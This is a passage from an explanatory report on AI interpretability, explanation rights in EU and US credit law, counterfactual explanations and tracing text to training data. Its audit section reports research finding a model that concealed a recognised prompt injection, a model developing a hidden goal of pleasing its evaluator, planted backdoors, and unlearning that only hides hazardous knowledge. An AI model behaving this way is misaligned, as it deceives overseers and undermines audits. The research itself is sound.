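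The 2020 paper also contained the original example of superposition. InceptionV1 seemed to spread its representation of cars across a group of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, not the arbitrary mixtures he would have found if a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while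 a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence about one family of image models, though it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes another neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to random-looking strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words with "pr".

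For large language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron in this type of model can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent are not comparable

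thezvi points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 percent, three years apart, are not directly comparable. One reason is that they come from different models. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between 1.7 and 70 percent. Better tools explain some of the gap, since the neurons of GPT-2 XL have not changed.

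But the criterion has changed. In 2023, an explanation had to account for a neuron's activation across text in general, whereas in the new audit the neuron only has to have one main job. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that is also weakly active in stories of other voyages. In a text of 1,000 tokens, such a neuron might have an activation of 10 on the five tokens that refer to the Titanic and switch between 0 and 2 on the rest. The explanation "the Titanic" would get every strong activation right but capture only about 29 percent of the variance, because there are so many weak activations, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test and pass the new one.

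Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also helps, because a neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing, and he warns against relying on the exact number. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Someone could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two meanings. Researchers can avoid some of this argument by testing whether a description lets them predict when the neuron will be active.

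### Naming, predicting and ruling out

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a very different figure. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the most advanced models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). His estimate does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because understanding a model can mean at least three things:

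- Naming a part. A researcher can say what a neuron responds to or what it contributes. In the insurer's chatbot, she might find a neuron for flood damage.
- Predicting behaviour. From what she has read inside the model, she can say what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. She might predict that the chatbot will wrongly confirm flood cover whenever a brochure uses the phrase "water damage".
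- Ruling out a mechanism. She can show that nothing in the model would produce a certain unwanted behaviour. For example, she might want to show that no wording whatsoever will make the chatbot reveal another customer's file.

A researcher who can name most of a model's parts may still be unable to predict what it will do. If an answer depends on 20 neurons and she has a 90 percent chance of reading each one correctly, her chance of reading all 20 correctly is about 12 percent, assuming her errors are independent. She would also have to know how the neurons combine and what the attention layers do, and the percentages in Cammarata's audit cover neither.

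Still, researchers have sometimes predicted behaviour from a partial reading. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an older study of image models, found that one model associated woks with noodles. This suggested that adding noodles to a corner of a picture of a frying pan could make the model label it a wok, which worked 45 percent of the time.

Ruling out a mechanism is much harder. OpenAI compares it to checking critical software, where engineers can review every path through the code or even prove that the program meets its specification, but nobody can do either for a large language model.

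Newsroom America also reports that Chris Potts at Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it does not make the underlying problems any easier. His first criticism was fair in October, when the language-model results were preliminary and the technical papers had not appeared. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

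### Experiments on language-model neurons

Some evidence for neurons came from outside Goodfire, months before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons, using gradients to find the ones that affected the output. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so a researcher needs no more neurons than features to explain a behaviour. People adopted autoencoders partly to get short explanations, so this result removes one reason for training a second network first.

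Goodfire published its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

The researchers first tested how many activations the model needs. On every run, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.) If the loss had started at 2, for instance, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. So the strong activations account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text, and Cammarata's emphasis on them is reasonable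 for such text. But the average loss would barely change if zeroing the weak activations damaged a mechanism that the model uses once in a million prompts.

They then looked at what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron mainly responded to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

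The third test addresses part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones the judge had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

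The judge would be less reliable in practice than the 95 percent figure implies. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of both active and inactive passages, then in a million passages it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000. Random text is also easier to reject than text on a closely related subject. The 73 percent figure is stronger evidence because it measures an effect on the model itself.

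These tests do much more than attach labels, but they mainly predict the activity of single neurons, not what the model will write. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks what text the results are based on, since an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before. The post suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes testing whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone. Goodfire's newly written texts partly meet the demand for novelty, but nobody has yet reported how the descriptions perform on the kinds of text the post lists.

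### What a neuron contributes

A neuron's output is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation, and the layer adds this output to the token's vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read which words these outputs promote.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a passage about a password-cracking tool and in another about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. The inputs alone seem unrelated, and an automated description of the neuron based on what activates it does not mention John. Some neurons may therefore have looked unreadable in earlier studies because researchers examined only what activated them.

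In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Without this consistency, anyone tracing a computation would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

Facts were spread widely, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, but someone could understand what each one stood for and still not know which ones the model needed to get the fact right.

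The 1 percent applies only to contributions that the lens can express as single tokens, so a neuron might add something else that the lens misses. The results are strong evidence for naming, especially together with Goodfire's, because the two groups used different methods on different models. The experiments on facts also predict some behaviour, but only for facts the researchers chose to study.

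### Combinations and missing parts

Nanda told reporters that the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. His other objection is that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have seen all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

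A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three. Most of these combinations surely do nothing of interest, but a list of what each neuron does on its own doesn't show an auditor which ones to check.

The neurons that nobody understands are another obstacle. If they make up 3 percent of a model's million neurons, there are 30,000 of them, enough to contain a small harmful mechanism. Sampling does not rule one out. An auditor who inspects 3,000 neurons at random and finds nothing suspicious can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1,000 of the million are suspicious.

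Cammarata's reply, which he calls highly speculative, is that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, where each answer restricts the ones that cross it. Mapping the whole network might then be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception, whose components may not match the everyday word. Larger models may help, because their neurons tend to be more specialised and so easier to recognise. If he is right, the unexplained part should shrink faster as the map grows. But Olah has said that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's otherwise hopeful essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*. No published map is complete enough to show which of them is right.

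IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. The essay slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, in thezvi's interpretation. Lowering that estimate is sensible for anyone, since readable neurons make every kind of inspection easier. But the worry is that inspectors will fail to find some mechanisms, and better labels for the known parts do little to resolve it.

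### Readings of internals in audits

Auditors can find problems in a model without understanding all of it. After OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were no longer sufficient for auditors, reading a model's internals became an obvious supplement, and Anthropic already does this. Punto Informatico's *Claude sviluppa uno spazio di lavoro simile al cervello umano* describes two findings made with the Jacobian lens. One model had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into the text it was processing, but did not mention it in its answer. Another was developing a hidden goal of satisfying its evaluator instead of following its instructions.

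Developers also cover such techniques in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Astral Codex Ten says its glossary of the field is based on the breakdown of methods in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, without additional training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output steered the model about as well as trained steering methods. An auditor with plenty of labelled examples should therefore still train a classifier, but neurons are more useful when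 she doesn't know in advance what to look for.

To study audits for hidden behaviour, Shone and Dunlap used models that researchers had deliberately given such behaviour through extra training. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found neurons behind the trained behaviour, which helped an auditor discover what the behaviour was. The method needs the original model, which outside auditors may not have. It worked on behaviour that had been planted, but a habit that arose gradually over the whole of training might be harder to isolate.

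The most practical finding concerns "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. After unlearning for cybersecurity, the tested models scored worse on questions about the subject, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who relied on the test scores would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In all these cases, the auditor found a real mechanism. She can confirm such a finding by changing the neurons and checking that the behaviour changes, as in the Dallas experiment. When she finds nothing, she cannot run a similar experiment, so a clean audit shows only that these methods did not detect a problem.

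### Models built to be readable

Rudin's advice to use models that people can follow directly is hard to apply to open-ended text, but developers can at least simplify a language model's internals. In an ordinary model, each neuron takes input from every number in a token's vector, so explaining why it was active may require considering thousands of connections. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to zero, so each neuron in these weight-sparse transformers has only a few connections.

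For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, the researchers could isolate a small circuit and follow it from beginning to end. They could name its parts and predict what it would do, which no one can do for most behaviour of a commercial model. They could also check the circuit for unwanted steps, but they could not do this for everything else the model had learned.

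A sparser model is less capable for its size, and the OpenAI researchers struggled to make the models much larger while keeping them readable. A company would have to either accept a weaker product or use the sparse model only as a simplified stand-in for studying a stronger one. If it used a stand-in, the company would need to check, as with any replacement model, whether it faithfully represents the stronger model.

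The retrained InceptionV1 is a more encouraging precedent, since its neurons became readable as a side effect of changes other researchers had made to improve learning. If the same holds for language models, developers may not have to choose between capability and readable neurons. However, even in InceptionV1, readable neurons are only a start toward ruling out a mechanism. Cammarata says he mostly understands that network, which is remarkable for a neural network of any size, but an engineer who had to certify it would need a more complete understanding.

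## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she wants to know whether the refusal was justified and what she can do about it. A list of the neurons involved in the model's output would be of little use to her.

### Causes and reasons

A cause of a decision helped to produce it, while a reason justifies it. A loan applicant who is told "Your income does not cover the repayments" has been given a reason. "The model lowered your score because of your postcode" states only a cause, and it may be true without justifying the decision, because living in a certain street does not make anyone less able to repay.

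Attribution scores and mechanistic explanations describe what caused a model's output. Even if researchers traced a loan refusal through every neuron, the applicant still could not tell whether the bank had treated her properly. To judge that, she needs to know the bank's lending standard and the facts the bank applied it to. She can then object that a fact is wrong (the missed payment was her brother's), that the bank misapplied its standard (it counted a grant as a debt), or that the standard itself is unfair.

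A person affected by a bank's decision cannot ignore its causes altogether, because a good reason for the decision may not reflect how the bank actually made it. A proper explanation gives a reason that was also a cause of the decision.

Debevoise describes a mortgage refusal letter that cites a low credit score, a high debt-to-income ratio and insufficient collateral. The letter adds that two delinquent accounts and heavy use of credit had lowered the score. The applicant can check whether the accounts are hers, appeal, or pay down her cards before applying again. The firm's comparison of AI with human decision-makers has a limit, however, because an applicant can argue with a loan officer, who can review the file and change her mind. If software makes the decision, the bank has to provide someone who can hear the applicant's argument, review the file and change the decision.

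A letter explaining a decision to one applicant reveals little about the standard behind it. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg distinguishes the people who set a decision system's goals, those who turn the goals into criteria, and those who apply the criteria to cases. She argues that they all need explanations from one another. An inscrutable model makes it harder to judge whether the criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and lending experts to work together. But an institution can still explain much about how it designed and uses the model, and Strandburg thinks such explanations can serve many of the purposes that explanations traditionally serve in rulemaking.

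Talia Gillis and Josh Simons want institutions to justify their decisions to regulators with real powers instead of to individuals. A regulator with all the files can see that a bank refuses nearly everyone from one district, which no single applicant can see. But the regulator is unlikely to discover that a missed payment counted against an applicant was actually their brother's. The two kinds of explanation help people find different errors, so it would be a mistake to drop either.

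### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people which different facts would have led to the result they wanted. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

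The ideal counterfactual changes the applicant's data as little as possible. To find it, software searches for altered data x′ that solve

argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between the real and the altered data. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises changing the data. The weight λ balances the two terms, and in practice the software raises it step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

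Pounds and years are not comparable, so the distance has to put all variables on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of variable k from its median. If five customers earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £70,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £40,000, and their median is £10,000. A change of £15,000 in income then counts as 1.5. The measure also favours changes to a few variables over small changes to all of them, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence.

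Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income minus twice her debts, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender requires a score of 25. She earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so her score is 10. With λ at 0.01, the search stops at an income of £40,000, which is still too low. With λ at 1, it reaches £44,950, and higher values bring it arbitrarily close to £45,000, the income at which her score would be 25.

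But other changes would also have got her the loan:

| Change | Income | Debts | Distance if the MAD of debts is £3,000 | Distance if the MAD of debts is £6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more | £45,000 | £10,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Repay debt | £30,000 | £2,500 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Some of both | £35,000 | £5,000 | 2.17 | 1.33 |

All three changes produce a score of exactly 25. The closest counterfactual is a 50 percent pay rise if the lender's customers mostly have similar debts, but repaying £7,500 if their debts vary more. The "smallest" change therefore depends partly on the other customers, even when the lender's formula and the applicant stay the same. A pay rise may also be useless to her as a suggestion, since she might have no prospect of one but have £7,500 in savings.

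Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals can be true at once, and recommend giving a varied set, chosen partly for what the person can change. This leaves the choice to the lender, which could mention income and omit a variable it would rather not discuss. A regulator could limit this discretion by requiring the lender to search all variables and report what it found.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With a crude distance measure, some answers were absurd, such as an earlier grade average of 8.4 or −1.6. With the measure described above and race restricted to the two values in the data, the answers were sensible.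 One student would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and race changed to white.

That answer is good evidence that the network used race. Nobody would accept race as a justification for the result, so a student who received that answer would have grounds for a complaint. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, the absence of race from a counterfactual does not prove that the network ignored it. Another student's answer might mention only the exam because changing the exam score reached the target with a smaller change.

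The basic method that Wachter and colleagues propose also treats variables as independent. An applicant may have to change jobs to earn £45,000, and a lender that values long employment may then refuse her again. They suggest calculating such changes together, though they think accurate causal models are too much to require of every lender. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she returns. A counterfactual therefore describes the decision already made and does not guarantee that a later application will succeed.

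### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

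Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has since taken a different view.

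The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) laid the groundwork. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its business customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

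The court rejected this last argument. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally would not have had the information to give one. The ruling left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorises credit scores, so it did not itself outlaw them.

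The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned what the explanation must contain. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how.

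A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Having a complex system does not excuse the company from explaining. For credit profiles, the court added that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the proposal by Wachter and colleagues, although the court lets national judges decide whether such information suffices in a given case.

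A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not set a general rule barring access to trade secrets. SCHUFA's response in the first case, giving a score but refusing to name the factors, would therefore no longer settle the request.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

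The GDPR rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so they may not apply to a bank if an employee really weighs each case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice, provided the deployer bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

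She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer owes her this explanation, not the provider. The provider's role is to supply instructions that enable the deployer to give one.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers systems on the Act's Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes tools for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance, but not a chatbot that answers questions about flood cover. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

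Its starting date is complicated. The Act's high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The EU then adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and published it on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postpones the duties in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for these systems. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected.

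Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so deferring Chapter III does not by itself postpone it. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the deferred part. The more natural reading is that the right has little practical effect until December 2027, because no system has the required high-risk status before then. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already protects her because it refers directly to the Annex III list, and courts may have to settle the point. Her GDPR rights do not depend on the outcome.

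### Specific reasons under US law

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of a decision, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific reasons why a creditor refused them credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the creditor must give the principal reasons. It is not enough to cite "our internal standards" or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A reason such as "two delinquent accounts" is specific enough for the applicant to check.

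Debevoise emphasises that the creditor does not have to describe every factor or how the model combined them. This makes the US duty narrower than the European one in some respects, but harder to evade with a general description of the procedure, because a lender could explain its whole system accurately and still not tell the applicant why it refused her.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not relieve them of the duty to give specific reasons for denying credit. This guidance only interprets the law, and the agency can withdraw it. The duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so a lender that cannot explain its model would still have to meet it if the guidance changed.

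### If a language model makes the decision

Suppose a bank asks a language model to approve or refuse a loan based on the applicant's file and to explain the decision briefly. If the model refuses the loan and cites low income, the bank could put that explanation in a letter that looks acceptable under both EU and US law, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. EU law requires the bank to explain the procedure "actually applied", and US law requires it to give the actual principal reasons. The model's explanation therefore meets neither standard unless the bank has checked it.

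The bank could check by running the application again with a different income, but it would have to do this many times because the model chooses tokens at random. Suppose the model approves the loan in 12 percent of runs at £30,000, in 55 percent at £45,000 and in 96 percent at £60,000. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan at £45,000 would then be wrong almost half the time. It would be more accurate to say that her chances would have been about even. But if the model approves her unchanged application in 12 percent of runs, her refusal was partly due to an unlucky draw, which is not a valid reason to refuse a loan.

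The bank can remove the randomness by setting the temperature close to zero, but a free-text application can still change in countless ways. Replacing "freelance" with "self-employed" might turn a refusal into an approval. There is no standard distance measure for judging whether that change is smaller than a rise in income, and the bank could hardly defend the wording as a reason. If the bank discovers such an effect, it has a problem with the decision itself as well as the explanation.

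The bank can meet these duties more easily if a language model does not make the decision. It could use the model only to extract facts, as in the earlier example of the employer, and then score those facts with a published formula. The letter to the applicant could then state the facts and the formula that the bank actually used. Under Article 86, the bank would also have to say that a language model had read her documents.

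Models that only advise are a harder case. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a numerical score, but its reasoning suggests that a model's recommendation may also count as the decision if an officer nearly always follows it. A bank therefore cannot safely assume that an officer's final signature takes it outside Article 22. The insurer's chatbot gave the customer a wrong answer about flood damage but did not decide her claim, so these rights probably do not apply, and she would have to rely on other law.

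### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

Legal rights to explanation are based on the assumption that people can use the explanations they receive. Recent experiments with language models suggest that explanations often increase people's trust without improving their judgment.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses, some correct and some incorrect. When a response included an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which gave people something to check.

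Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) also found, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, that participants overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that reflected the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to the actual accuracy, but this works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether its answers are correct.

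An experiment can easily miss such an effect if it measures only how often people reach the right answer. Suppose a model is right on 80 questions out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 70 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, so they judge 66 answers correctly. With explanations, they accept 85 and 70 percent, and judge 74 correctly, but they also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 10. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers shrinks from 20 to 15 percentage points. They do better overall because they trust a mostly reliable model more, and with a worse model the same explanations would do harm.

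Explanations have done better where they exposed an obvious fault. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After LIME showed that it relied on the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The study was small and had no separate control group, but the result makes sense, because relying on snow to identify a wolf is a much easier mistake to recognize than a subtle error in a paragraph about insurance law.

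None of these experiments tested people contesting a decision about themselves. An applicant has an advantage over the participants because she knows her own income and debts. She can use this knowledge to check an explanation that cites specific facts, but not one that only makes general remarks about her "overall profile".

### Explanations from outside the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, think that researchers have focused too much on the inside of the model. They ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a schoolboy who uses ChatGPT for his homework. They cite studies in which popular explanation methods proved ineffective or even risky, and systems that had no measurable effect on their users. Many of these systems told people things they could already guess, could not easily verify or could not act on. Ehsan and Riedl therefore judge an explanation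 by whether it is actionable, meaning that it helps someone do something such as change an input, contest a decision or decide when not to use the system.

In one scenario, a salesman, Aziz, uses an AI tool to set a price for a client. The tool lists the factors behind its recommendation, including sales targets, costs and what other clients pay. Aziz offers the price, and the client walks out. The list may have been accurate, but it left out the facts Aziz most needed to know, which were that more than 65 percent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation and that a director had sold the product at a loss because the pandemic had cut customers' budgets.

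Ehsan and Riedl call this kind of information social transparency. It shows who did what with the tool's recommendations, when and why, and it works even if nobody can see inside the model. They report that in a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, it helped people decide how much to trust the system and gave them grounds to challenge it. However, if most colleagues reject a tool's advice out of habit, Aziz may learn to ignore good recommendations.

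Ehsan and Riedl also describe a way to test a language model's answer without looking inside the model. Software splits the user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check, then tests whether the model gets those right. For the insurer's customer, the smaller questions might cover the date of the document the chatbot is using and the list of exclusions in her policy. Ehsan and Riedl report that this helped users judge whether to trust the model's answer. The test can show that the chatbot is unreliable on the subject, but correct answers to the smaller questions would not prove the main answer right.

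The claim that people would not understand a model even if they could see inside it now needs some qualification, since researchers can interpret many individual neurons. It still holds for most people affected by a decision. Seeing inside a bank's model would help a loan applicant less than learning that the model had never processed an application from a freelancer, that officers overturn a third of its refusals on appeal, and which officer will hear her appeal.

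## Tracing a text to its sources and to the system that wrote it

The insurer's chatbot told its customer that her policy covered flood damage. The model may have learned this from its training data, or taken it from a document that the software supplied with the question, such as the old brochure. If the insurer denies that its chatbot wrote the sentence, the customer also needs a way to trace the text to the system that produced it.

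The link to the training data is the hardest to establish. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that training transfers knowledge from the data into the weights, but the weights do not record which documents it came from. Tracing an output to its training documents therefore requires the training data as well as the model.

### Searching for the same words

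The simplest method is to search the training data for passages that also appear in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later rounds of training. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

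The search is fast because the researchers prepared an index in advance that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, like words in a dictionary. To find the longest match for the text starting at a given token of the answer, the software looks up where that text would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries contains the longest match. The software runs this lookup for all tokens of the answer in parallel.

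Many matches are stock phrases, so OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer. Two tokens that each make up 1 in 100,000 tokens of the data have a product of 10⁻¹⁰, lower than the 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ of five tokens that each make up 1 in 50. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents per passage and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

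A match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the document caused the output or supports what it says. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that Seattle had built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found ten documents with the same wording. A user can open the original web page to check the fact. But so many pages mention it that removing any one from the training data would probably have made no difference to the output.

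The highlighted text can also be misleading. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that *OLMoTrace* merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data. If one document contains "covers damage from burst pipes" and another contains "burst pipes and floods", the tool could highlight "covers damage from burst pipes and floods" as one passage.

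A verbatim search can also miss the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code and searched for the original. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents contained.

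Even an accurate search may reveal little about the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that when OLMo answered moral questions, 86 percent of the matching tokens were in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent were in the decision. The low figure is unsurprising because a decision is only a few words long, but the matches still don't explain why the model decided as it did.

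### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a document had been missing from the training data, or had appeared in it twice. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the document, but nobody can do this for billions of documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the estimate as

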